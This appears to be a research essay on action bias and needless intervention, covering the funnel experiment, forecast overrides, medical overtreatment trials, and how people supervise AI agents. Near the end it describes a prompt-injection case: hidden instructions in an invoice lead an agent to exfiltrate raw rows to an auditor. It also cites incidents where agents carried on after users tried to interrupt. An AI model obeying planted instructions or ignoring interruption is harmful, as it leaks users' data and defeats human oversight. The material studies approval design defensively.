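The American statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel and a marble to teach managers about needless correction. An operator drops the marble through the funnel at a target, marks where it stops, and decides whether to move the funnel before the next drop. *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) describes several rules for moving the funnel, in a demonstration that Deming credited to Lloyd Nelson. One tempting rule is to correct every miss in full. If the marble lands 3 centimetres to the right of the target, the operator moves the funnel 3 centimetres to the left.

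Let f be the funnel's distance from the target. Each drop adds an independent random error e, with an average of zero and variance σ². If the funnel is well aimed and the operator leaves it alone, the misses have variance σ². If the operator corrects in full after an error e₁, then:

new funnel position = f − (f + e₁) = −e₁

next miss = e₂ − e₁, with variance σ² + σ² = 2σ²

The variance doubles because each result now contains the previous drop's error as well as its own. The typical miss grows by about 41%.

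Suppose an agent orders lunches for an office where demand varies at random, and its standing order matches average demand. Each day, the supervisor cuts the order by the last surplus or raises it by the last shortage. The table shows lunches left over (+) or missing (−).

| Day | Agent's order left alone | Supervisor corrects in full |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | +3 | +3 |
| Tuesday | −2 | −5 |
| Wednesday | −4 | −2 |
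| Thursday | +1 | +5 |
| Friday | +2 | +1 |
| Average squared error | 6.8 | 12.8 |

Smaller corrections do less damage. If a supervisor corrects a fraction a of each error, the variance becomes 2σ² / (2 − a), so correcting half of each error raises the variance by a third. Placing the funnel directly over the spot where the last marble landed is much worse. A supervisor does the same thing by telling an agent to make each report like the previous one. The errors then accumulate, and by the twentieth report the variance is 20σ².

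The Deming Institute calls such changes "tampering" when managers make them without studying why results vary. People can tamper without being biased toward action. In Olsen's version of the demonstration, which uses a toy dart gun, at least some students tell the shooter to aim left after a dart lands to the right. They have probably mistaken chance for a fault in the aim. A supervisor who knew the errors were random and corrected them anyway would be showing action bias.

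The calculation also assumes a stable process. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that stable processes are uncommon in industries that run continuously, where active control has worked very well for decades. Suppose the agent orders d lunches too many every day, on top of the random errors. Leaving the orders alone gives an average squared error of σ² + d², while full correction gives 2σ², so correcting is better once d is larger than σ. In the example σ is about 2.6, so even this crude method would reduce the error if the steady surplus were 3 lunches.

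Waiting would usually work even better. If the supervisor watches for ten days and then makes one correction equal to the average error, the variance afterwards is only 1.1σ², though the office has to put up with the surplus in the meantime.

### Forecasters who adjust the computer

Companies that forecast sales by computer keep the original forecast on file when an employee changes it, so researchers can check whether the change made it more accurate. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. At three of them, the changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy.

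*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier article about four British-based companies, suggests that forecasters made some very small changes to forecasts to show that they were still doing their job. The food manufacturer's staff changed 91% of its forecasts. Forecasters tend to make a large change only when they have solid information, because managers will notice if it goes wrong.

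A consultant also told Fildes and Goodwin that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early and accept the later ones unchanged. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the earlier prediction that tired people intervene less when the default takes effect unless they act.

The direction of a change mattered as well as its size. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) gives the figures for the three manufacturers.

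| Type of change | Average error before | Average error after | Right direction, small changes | Right direction, large changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the forecast | 29.1% | 39.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Lowering the forecast | 46.9% | 26.6% | 63% | 79% |

The median error fell even for raised forecasts, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very bad increases caused most of the added error. The measure also somewhat exaggerates that added error, because a forecast can be too high by any percentage of actual sales but too low by at most 100%.

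Fildes and Goodwin attribute the bad increases to optimism, which sales and marketing staff encourage. An optimistic forecaster expects the change to help, so these errors are poor evidence of action bias. The small tweaks are better evidence, and a laboratory experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995), cited by Fildes and colleagues, is better still. People in the experiment kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed that this was losing them money and making the forecasts less accurate than if they had left them alone. They may still have hoped to do better next time.

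The fourth company, a retailer, shows why interventions shouldn't be judged too quickly. When its staff raised a forecast, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. But the staff were often trying to keep enough stock that the shop would seldom run out, rather than to predict the most likely sales, and Fildes and Goodwin accept that their error measure was unfair to them. Someone who judged supervisors of agents only by how fast the work got done could make the same mistake, and count an interruption to protect a client's privacy as a needless delay.

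### Overrides in shops and online

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a randomized experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. The company's automated tool recommended removing certain parts from its stores, and merchants could overrule it and keep them. For each part, the company followed the tool's recommendation in a random selection of stores and the merchants' decisions in the others.

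The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered profits on mature and declining parts but raised them on newer parts, whose sales were still growing. Merchants may have known things about the newer parts that the sales records didn't yet reflect.

These overrides don't show that the merchants preferred to act. Overruling the tool took some effort, but it also kept the parts on the shelves, so a merchant who disliked removing parts would have made the same overrides as one who liked interfering with the tool. The trial is therefore weak evidence of why merchants overrode the tool, though it is good evidence of how the overrides affected profits.

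At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, algorithms set prices unless a manager overrides them with a bigger discount. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at the company. In the first, with 32,000 products, Zalando blocked some of the overrides that it predicted would do badly, and profits rose. In the second, with 650,000 products, it blocked overrides regardless of how well it predicted they would do. Revenue fell, and profit did not change significantly.

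In the second experiment, the overrides expected to do well did raise profits, so the lack of an overall effect hid a mix of good and bad decisions. Managers followed fashion closely and could spot trends that the algorithm missed. But they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could vary it by country. A bad override could therefore come from crude pricing rather than an urge to act.

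### How often users interrupt agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user stops it. Over a similar range of experience, the share of sessions in which users approved everything automatically rose from about 20% to over 40%.

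Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this explanation. New users interrupt 5% of turns and use automatic approval in 20% of sessions, while experienced users interrupt 9% of turns and use it in 40% of sessions. If all interruptions happened in sessions with automatic approval, new users would interrupt about 25% of turns in those sessions and experienced users about 22%. On this rough assumption, wider use of automatic approval could explain the overall rise without a growing urge to interfere. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder work, and that the product's settings at the time steered beginners towards approving by hand.

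The reasons for interrupting also give little sign of how many interruptions were needless. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had all the help they needed (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Claude itself classified these reasons from the transcripts. The 17% group includes both stopping a frozen agent, which is sensible, and stopping a slow one, which might be action bias.

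Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. A better agent would explain both changes, so they don't show that intervening less improved results.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that users sometimes stopped an agent to prevent mistakes, especially ones they couldn't undo. They did this particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat because of errors. Like the coach whose team has just lost, these users had recently seen a failure. Their caution is sensible if the earlier error makes another likely, but it is action bias if they know that it doesn't.

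Refusals of safe commands in the browser game look similar, but they left the default in place.

### Whether interruptions improve the work

People who work with agents report that human help matters. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked participants to recall the most serious difficulty in each of their tasks. Of 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty and response, 76% moved forward through human intervention and 23% because the agent recovered by itself. The most common interventions were adding context or clarifying the request (35.2%) and diagnosing the problem or changing the method (34.7%). People took over the work in only 0.7% of cases.

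Because the participants described only their worst difficulties, the 76% doesn't cover interruptions when work is going well. It may also overstate how much the agents needed help, because an agent that a person rescued after two minutes might have recovered on its own after five. The study cites an OpenAI report that over half of successful tasks lasting four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, but that figure may overstate the need for help for the same reason.

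Stopping an agent partway can do damage. *DeskCraft* (2026) tested two agents, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4, on professional tasks with a user who sometimes stepped in. Both did best when the user gave concrete corrections and worse when the user interrupted the workflow and forced them to revise their plan. The tasks in the two groups differed, so interruption may not explain the whole gap. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes earlier work by Wu and colleagues in which models performed much worse when users interrupted their reasoning or changed the problem midway.

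Both results concern interruptions that the agent then has to work around. Measuring action bias would require comparing the same sound piece of work with and without a needless interruption, which neither result does. The test with two copies of a system, described earlier, could make that comparison if the second copy started at the moment of the interruption. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) observes that research on agents has concentrated on how to give users control and paid less attention to when they should use it.

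### The case for intervening often

Supervisors who seldom intervene may lose the ability to do it well. Experience with the subject seems to help when work goes wrong. In Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found evidence of full success in 15% of experts' sessions and 4% of novices' sessions. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for other users.

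But these figures don't show that frequent intervention builds skill. Anthropic measured expertise partly by whether the user or the agent tended to correct the other, so people who made good corrections were more likely to count as experts. Also, most of this expertise was knowledge of the subject, which people can gain without interrupting an agent.

A stronger argument for stepping in early is that supervisors may not regain control in time for a later intervention to be useful. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents, reports that in 54 of 60 relevant cases users regained control only after consequential actions had begun or finished. In 17 of 42 cases, the agent carried on after users tried to interrupt. The study covers only cases that went wrong, so these proportions don't apply to ordinary work. But they do show why a supervisor might stop an agent on a suspicion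 instead of waiting to be sure. They are also a reason to keep a working stop button, though that doesn't require pressing it often.

The remaining argument is that one useful intervention can save more than many needless ones cost. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention an automated pricing error that listed thousands of products at £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. If a needless check wastes £20 of a seller's time, preventing one £100,000 loss would cover 5,000 needless checks.

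### How many needless interventions are too many

Let u be the share of interventions that stop an unsound action. Intervening is better than leaving the agent alone when u exceeds one minus the approval threshold:

u > G / (L + G)

With the figures from the earlier examples, the share of useful interventions needed to break even varies enormously.

| What the supervisor stops | Lost if needless (G) | Saved if useful (L) | Useful share needed |
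|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting old files | 10 minutes | 1,200 minutes | 0.8% (1 in 121) |
| Restarting a server while the website is down | 300 minutes | 1,200 minutes | 20% (1 in 5) |
| Editing files that are easy to restore | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 67% (2 in 3) |

A supervisor could therefore halt 120 sound deletions for every unsound one without doing harm overall, but halting edits as freely would waste a lot of time.

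The break-even share rises if interventions are unreliable or disruptive. If only half of the useful ones stop the deletion in time, about 1 in 61 must be useful. If instead every interruption causes an average of 3 minutes' extra work, because the agent sometimes loses its place, 1 in 93 must be useful. The share falls if supervisors gain skill from interrupting. If the practice from each interruption is worth 4 minutes, about 1 in 200 is enough, though a supervisor who could learn as much by reading the agent's work afterwards shouldn't count that benefit.

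G is hard to estimate for real agents. Anthropic reports that business users in auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), which may reflect the time saved by not stopping for approval. But those users chose auto mode, and the busiest programmers may have been the most likely to choose it.

A supervisor whose interventions save time overall may still intervene too often. Suppose a supervisor halts 200 deletions. Half look suspicious, and 5 of those 100 are unsound, so halting them saves 6,000 minutes and wastes 950. The other 100 look routine, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, so halting them saves 120 minutes on average and wastes 999. Halting all 200 therefore saves an average of about 4,170 minutes compared with never intervening, but halting only the suspicious deletions would save about 880 more.

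Supervisors would struggle to learn this from experience. Someone who halts 20 deletions a month, with 1 in 121 of them unsound, will make a useful intervention about once every six months, and will probably see that one as proof that all the others were worthwhile.

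## What reduces unnecessary action: evidence from trials

Supervisors seldom learn from experience that they step in too often, so any correction must come from elsewhere. Medical researchers have tested several remedies for unnecessary treatment, mainly for antibiotics and elective surgery. Their trials involved doctors and patients, not people who supervise AI agents, and measured how often people acted but not why. A remedy that reduced prescribing may therefore have worked on doctors who give in to their patients as well as on those with a commission bias.

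### Better judgement or only less treatment

An intervention may reduce unnecessary treatment by helping doctors recognise who needs treatment, or only by making them more reluctant to treat anyone. Suppose doctors give antibiotics to 90% of the patients who need them and 13% of those who don't, and an intervention cuts the 13% to 6%. If the doctors have become better at telling the two groups apart, they can still treat 90% of the patients who need antibiotics. If they have only become more reluctant, with their sensitivity (d′) unchanged, they would treat about 80% of those patients, according to the signal detection formulas. Researchers who counted only unnecessary prescriptions couldn't tell which of these had happened.

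Charging patients part of the price of their care is meant to discourage unnecessary care, but Zadro and Maher (2022), in *Overview of the Drivers of Low-Value Care*, warn that it may also lead people to take less of their medication and skip preventive care.

### Written justification and comparison with peers

Antibiotics don't help people with colds or flu, and usually don't help those with acute bronchitis, yet doctors often prescribe them. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes an 18-month trial of three ways to reduce such prescribing, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2016. The trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers randomly assigned each practice none, one, two or all three of the methods, so they could estimate each one's effect separately. All the clinicians, including the control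 group, also received education about the prescribing guidelines.

"Accountable justification" required clinicians to type a reason when they ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses. In an earlier pilot, described in *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, an alert summarised the guidelines and told the clinician that other clinicians would be able to read the reason in the patient's record. If the clinician typed nothing, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Clinicians who cancelled the order did not have to give a reason.

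"Suggested alternatives" offered other treatments on the ordering screen. "Peer comparison" was a monthly email that compared each clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with those of the clinicians with the lowest rates.

The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for these illnesses, during the trial and in the year after the remedies stopped.

| Practices | Start of trial | After 18 months | Start of follow-up year | End of follow-up year |
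|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Antibiotic prescribing fell by 11 percentage points even in the control practices. Their clinicians had received the education and volunteered for a study of their prescribing, and rates were falling anyway. A fair measure of each remedy is therefore the additional fall compared with the control group. Prescribing fell 7.0 points further with written justification (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), or about one fewer antibiotic prescription for every 14 visits. It fell 5.2 points further with peer comparison (1.6 to 6.9).

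Suggested alternatives had an estimated effect of 5.0 points, almost the same as peer comparison, but the effect was not statistically significant, so it is unclear from this trial whether offering alternatives helps. Combining remedies did not detectably change their effects.

Most of the effect of written justification disappeared during the follow-up year. Practices that had used it started the year 8.1 percentage points below the control group and ended it only 1.6 points below. For peer comparison, the gap shrank from 9.4 points to 5.5, and peer comparison was the only remedy that still made a statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest that clinicians may quickly have noticed when the on-screen prompts disappeared, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves. This is speculation, since the trial did not measure self-image. The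 follow-up also lasted only one year.

An earlier pilot suggests caution about the size of these effects. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, prescribing for the same kinds of illness fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but the researchers couldn't link the fall to any of the three interventions. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* gives the pilot's odds ratio as 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 2.29. The pilot was therefore too small to tell whether an intervention halved the odds of a prescription or doubled them.

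### Whether the doctors' judgement improved

Doctors have to explain in writing why they prescribe an antibiotic but never why they withhold one, so the requirement could discourage necessary prescriptions. This risk is limited because the alert appears only for illnesses where the guidelines advise against antibiotics. In the pilot, the alert also did not appear for patients whose chronic conditions made them exceptions. Similarly, the emails compared only inappropriate prescriptions. If they had compared all antibiotic prescriptions, a doctor could have improved their ranking by refusing antibiotics to somebody with pneumonia.

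The pilot also recorded prescribing for sinusitis and sore throats, which sometimes do need antibiotics. The prescribing rate for these conditions fell only from 50.3% to 44.7%. In signal detection terms, the distance between the two groups of patients grew from about 0.7 standard deviations to about 1.5. If doctors had only become more reluctant to prescribe, that distance would have stayed the same and the rate for sinusitis and sore throats would have dropped to about 17%. So the doctors seem to have become more selective.

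The improvement in prescribing for colds may partly reflect relabelled diagnoses. A doctor who wants to prescribe without an argument can record sinusitis instead of a cold, which improves the figures for colds without changing what patients receive. Relabelling can't explain the whole improvement, because prescribing for all respiratory infections together also fell, from 38.7% to 24.2%. But these figures cover every clinician in the pilot, including those who received no remedy, so they are not evidence that the remedies made anyone more selective.

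The larger trial's main outcome was the prescribing rate, which does not show whether some patients went without antibiotics they needed. That risk was probably small for the patients in the trial, which excluded people with other serious conditions or infections. It could be greater if a hospital used the same methods to reduce prescribing for sicker patients.

### Delayed prescriptions

A doctor who is unsure whether an infection will clear up can prescribe antibiotics and ask the patient to use them only if they get worse or don't improve within a few days. The patient leaves with a prescription, and the doctor has not refused. The default also changes, because the patient has to do something to start the antibiotics.

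The delay also shows which patients need treatment, which nobody knew at the consultation. Suppose 5 of 100 patients are going to get worse and need antibiotics, but the doctor can't tell which. Prescribing to everyone immediately treats 95 people needlessly. If the patients wait, the 5 can start treatment when they get worse. Even if another 25 lose patience and take the drug anyway, the delay has prevented 70 needless treatments. Whether it is worthwhile then depends on how much the late start harms the 5.

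*Delayed antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infections* (Stuart, Hounkpatin and colleagues, 2021) pooled data on individual patients from earlier studies to compare delayed prescriptions with immediate antibiotics and with no antibiotics. A 2021 correction to the article reports how ill patients felt afterwards, on a seven-point scale. Scores for patients with delayed prescriptions differed by 0.02 points from those of patients who got antibiotics immediately (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.15), and by 0.003 points from those of patients who got none (−0.12 to 0.11).

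This is good evidence that waiting doesn't make the average patient feel noticeably worse, but weaker evidence about patients who needed treatment and got it late. If 1 patient in 500 became three points worse because of the delay, the average would move by only 0.006 points, far too little for the comparison to detect. Researchers have to measure serious complications separately. *Rationale, design and organization of the delayed antibiotic prescription (DAP) trial* (de la Poza Abad, Mas Dalmau et al., 2013) describes a trial designed to test safety as well as efficacy in patients with uncomplicated infections.

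The severity scores also don't show how many people took the antibiotics, and the amount of unnecessary treatment prevented depends on that. Still, a delayed prescription has an advantage over the alerts and emails because it moves the decision to a time when the answer is clearer, so the doctor doesn't need to be more reluctant or more perceptive.

### Changed defaults

An ordering system can tick a test in advance, so that the doctor has to untick it to avoid ordering it. The lung specialists described earlier were 18 percentage points less likely to investigate an unlikely blood clot when they had to add the tests themselves than when the tests were already ticked. This suggests that leaving tests unticked could reduce unnecessary testing, though the patients were hypothetical and the result was barely statistically significant.

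A default affects necessary tests too. Suppose 10 of 100 patients need a test, and leaving the test unticked by default cuts testing by 18 percentage points both among those who need it and among those who don't. About 16 people avoid an unnecessary test, and about 2 miss one they needed. The change does more good than harm only if a missed test is less than nine times as bad as an unnecessary one. Missing a test for a suspected clot in the lung could easily be worse than that.

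In the same survey's septic shock case, the option to leave the treatment unchanged led more specialists to make the worse choice. A default reflects the judgement of whoever set it and doesn't improve anyone's judgement, so it suits decisions where the same answer is right for nearly everyone.

### Patient decision aids

Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the benefits and harms of each option and help patients work out what matters most to them. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* notes that the options can include the "status quo (no change)". An aid can therefore list waiting as an alternative to an operation, which doctors with a commission bias may fail to do.

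*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review of medical research, combined 209 trials of these aids with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, the aids raised patients' knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100. Patients were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). If 40 in 100 patients made such a choice with usual care, 70 would with an aid. The aids did not change how much patients regretted their decisions, and they added only about a minute and a half to a consultation when doctor and patient used them together.

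The effect of decision aids on the number of operations is much less impressive than some people have hoped. Zadro and Maher repeat a 2014 estimate that about 20% of elective operations would be unwanted if patients were well informed and not under time pressure. The 2017 edition of the Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues) estimated from 18 studies that people who used an aid were 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery, a result on the edge of statistical significance.

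Cheng, Bansback and colleagues (2023), in *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries*, combined 42 trials and found that decision aids made almost no difference to how many patients chose the more invasive treatment. It was 46.7% of patients who used an aid and 47.9% of those who didn't, a relative reduction of 3%, with a confidence interval from a 10% reduction to a 4% increase. The six trials that followed patients for longer, typically about nine months, found no clear difference either.

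The average may hide opposite effects on different operations. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that people who used an aid chose the operation less often.

| Operation | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower back surgery | 0.70 | 0.49 to 1.01 |
| Implanting a heart pump | 0.77 | 0.51 to 1.15 |
| Caesarean | 0.99 | 0.87 to 1.14 |
| Knee or hip replacement | 1.01 | 0.89 to 1.15 |
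| Hysterectomy, or preventive removal of breasts or ovaries | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.24 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the effect varied with the type of surgery, but their test for differences between types was not significant (p = 0.08). They rated the certainty of the evidence on treatment choice as very low. The results for back surgery look promising but come from only two trials.

An aid can improve patients' choices even if the number of operations barely changes. Suppose 50 of 100 patients would normally have surgery. If an aid leads 10 of them to decline it and 10 of the others to accept it, the total is still 50, but 20 people have changed their minds, perhaps all for good reasons. Cheng and colleagues found that patients who used an aid were about twice as likely to make a choice that fitted their values, based on the four trials that measured this, though the size of the effect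 varied a lot between trials.

Stacey and colleagues also found effects in both directions. Patients given a decision aid were 12% less likely to choose a blood test that screens for prostate cancer, but 65% more likely to start a new diabetes medicine. The diabetes figure comes from only 447 people. If it is right, decision aids improve judgement rather than push patients towards inaction, and in this respect they are the best remedy.

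Decision aids may be a poor remedy for action bias itself. Most people in the cancer experiment described earlier chose surgery even when they had read that it would lower their chance of survival. Information doesn't help much if someone understands it and still can't bear to wait. Decision aids also allow for the wish to act, because a patient who values having done everything possible and chooses surgery has made a choice that matches their values.

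There is little evidence that the aids cause patients to miss treatment they need. Stacey and colleagues reported no difference in anxiety or general health, and Cheng and colleagues found no effect on patients' own reports of their health. These are averages, though, so like the symptom scores for delayed prescriptions, they could hide harm to a few patients.

Doctors also have to use the aids. For *Clinician Needs and Requirements for a Decision Aid Navigator* (2025), Morse, Reale and colleagues interviewed 13 clinicians about software that finds the right aid for each patient. Some considered the aids redundant, and all 13 wanted the software built into the health record. One asked whether such tools would "add extra clicks".

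### Giving inaction a plan

Some patients with slow-growing cancers have regular tests instead of immediate treatment, which doctors call "active surveillance". This differs from doing nothing because the patient knows the date of the next test and which result would lead to treatment. The name also makes waiting sound like something the doctor is doing.

Giving inaction a new name may not be enough to reduce unnecessary action. In antibiotic experiments by Thorpe and colleagues, describing rest as an active treatment did not reduce demand for antibiotics. Participants did not receive a schedule of checks, however, so the experiments don't show whether a plan that included one would have worked better.

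A trial could separate the effect of the name from that of the content by giving patients one of four offers. Half would hear "active surveillance" and half "no treatment for now". Some patients in each half would also get a date for the next check and a list of symptoms that should bring them back sooner. If the date and list mattered most, patients who received them should accept waiting more readily under either name. The trial should also record whether patients came back when those symptoms appeared, because a reassuring name could make people wait too long and a clear list of symptoms should protect them from that.

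Another approach is to give people a harmless action in place of a harmful one. *Evidencing general acceptability of open-label placebo use for tackling overtreatment* (Krockow, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) proposes this as a remedy for action bias. A doctor might offer lozenges for a cold, or a pill that both doctor and patient know to be a placebo. Something similar is already common in Britain, where 97% of family doctors in a 2013 survey had at some time given a treatment with no proven effect on the patient's illness, often because the patient wanted something.

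Krockow and colleagues asked a representative sample of 980 British people about a patient with a respiratory infection who wanted treatment but did not need antibiotics. People generally supported replacing the antibiotics with an honestly labelled treatment that eased the symptoms. They were less keen to receive a placebo themselves. In another experiment, with 1,177 people, placebos and no treatment were both more acceptable for an infection than for depression or pain. The researchers also varied the words used for placebos, but this does not show how best to describe waiting.

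These studies measured opinions, so they don't show that doctors would prescribe fewer antibiotics. Even if giving placebos instead worked, it wouldn't remove the preference for action and might strengthen it, since a patient who always leaves with a pill learns to expect one. A placebo could also reassure someone whose illness is getting worse. Participants in the focus groups therefore stressed "safety-netting", which means telling patients when to come back. Giving a placebo with that advice is much like active surveillance, except that the patient also has something to take.

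### Training and checklists

The case for training doctors rests on the assumption that they act unnecessarily because they don't know better. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the plan for the Boston and Los Angeles trial, questions this assumption. If doctors already know that antibiotics don't cure colds, telling them again may achieve little. Every clinician in the trial received education, and written justification and peer comparison still made a difference, which fits this view. This result doesn't show that education was useless, because no group went without it.

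The education covered prescribing guidelines, not action bias, so the trial did not test whether doctors can learn to notice their own urge to act. The trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan did not test this either, because it studied automation bias and had no untrained group for comparison.

To counter commission bias, Fernainy, Frederickson and Menendez (2026), in *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making*, recommend a "consider doing nothing" checklist, in which the surgical team pauses before scheduling an operation and discusses whether the evidence favours leaving the patient alone. They also suggest training with simulated cases designed to provoke biases. For other biases, they recommend appointing someone to argue against the plan, and reviewing good outcomes as well as bad ones to see whether the reasoning was sound.

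The checklist and the training are proposals, and Fernainy and colleagues report no trial of either. They describe their article as a narrative review that doesn't measure how much each bias affects surgeons. They mention a systematic review in which reflecting on the reasons for a decision could help to reduce surgical errors, but an operation can be unnecessary even if it involves no errors. They also call shared decision-making "the antidote" to commission bias because many well-informed patients choose conservative treatment. The trials that Cheng and colleagues combined give little support for that as a general rule, although back surgery may be an exception.

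The checklist might work for the same reason as written justification, if surgeons think harder about an operation when they have to defend it to colleagues. It might also become a formality. To find out, a trial would have to follow the patients whose operations the team cancelled as well as those who had surgery, because otherwise a team that cancelled necessary operations would look successful. The trial would also have to run long enough to show whether the discussion still has an effect once it is routine, since the effect of written justification had largely disappeared a year after the prompts stopped.

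The table separates what researchers have measured from what they have proposed.

| Remedy | How it is meant to work | Effect | Duration | Harm from too little action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written justification | Doctors must explain a doubtful prescription where colleagues can read it | 7.0 points fewer unnecessary antibiotics than in the control group | Mostly gone a year after it ended | Not visible in the main outcome, which was prescribing |
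| Peer comparison | Emails make restraint the norm | 5.2 points fewer | Smaller but still significant a year after it ended | Not visible in the main outcome |
| Suggested alternatives | The ordering screen offers something else to do | 5.0 points fewer, but possibly none | No significant difference after a year | Not visible in the main outcome |
| Delayed prescription | The patient waits until the need is clearer | Symptoms about as severe as with immediate antibiotics or none | Applies to one illness at a time | Average symptoms no worse; averages could hide rare serious cases |
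| Changed default | Doctors tend to leave a preset option alone | 18 points less testing when nobody had ordered the tests, in an invented case | One answer per doctor | Likely if the preset option is wrong, as in the septic shock case |
| Patient decision aid | Patients see all the options, including waiting | Choices 1.75 times as likely to fit patients' values; little change in surgery overall | No clear effect on surgery at about nine months | No increase in regret and no difference in average health |
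| Calling rest a treatment | Waiting feels like acting | None found: about 10% still wanted antibiotics | One answer per person | Not applicable, since the choices were imaginary |
| Harmless substitute | The patient gets something to take | Public support; effect on prescribing unknown | Unknown | Possible if it reassures someone who is getting worse |
| "Consider doing nothing" checklist, or training about biases | The team notices the urge to act | Proposed by Fernainy and colleagues without a trial | Unknown | Unknown |

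## Designing approval so that waiting is a real option

A doctor who writes a delayed prescription can wait without refusing the patient. With most permission prompts, a supervisor can only approve the action, reject it, or leave the agent idle. Two experiments from 2026 tested changes to how people approve agents' actions. Neither let participants postpone a decision until they knew more, so the results are relevant to action bias but don't measure it.

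### Showing what led up to a request

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks harmless if the approval prompt shows only this step.

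In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on requests like this one. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen, each judged six safe and six unsafe requests, making 960 decisions in all. The plain prompt briefly described the action. The detailed prompt added specifics such as the file and the recipient. The log screen also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in chronological order. The organised screen contained the same facts as the log screen, but it highlighted the relevant events and stated in one place that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent wanted to send it to the auditor. Volunteers still had to decide whether that broke the user's instructions.

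The table adds d′ and c, calculated from each group's pooled answers with the earlier formulas. With the plain prompt, for example, volunteers refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests (H = 0.45) and 10 of 120 safe ones (F = 0.083).

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 1.26 | +0.75 | 16.3 s |
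| Detailed prompt | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 1.45 | +0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Log screen | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 1.60 | +0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Organised screen | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 1.77 | +0.19 | 33.2 s |

Volunteers with fuller screens were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones (d′ was 1.77 rather than 1.26) and leaned less towards approving (c was 0.19 rather than 0.75). The second difference seems to have mattered more. The change in d′ alone would have reduced unsafe approvals from 55% to about 45%. The change in c alone would have reduced them to about 33%, but it would also have reduced approvals of safe requests to about 79%.

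The rise in discrimination (d′) is less certain than the fall in c. Even if all the decisions had been independent, which they weren't, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 0 to 1.1 for the rise in d′ and from 0.3 to 0.8 for the fall in c. Pooling people with different response biases can also distort both measures, so these figures are a rough guide.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the facts may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, volunteers' rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised screen than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Volunteers also decided about five seconds faster with the organised screen. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, they approved the same number of unsafe requests, 7 of 30, with each screen.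 Hossain and colleagues did not register their analyses in advance, and they describe them as exploratory.

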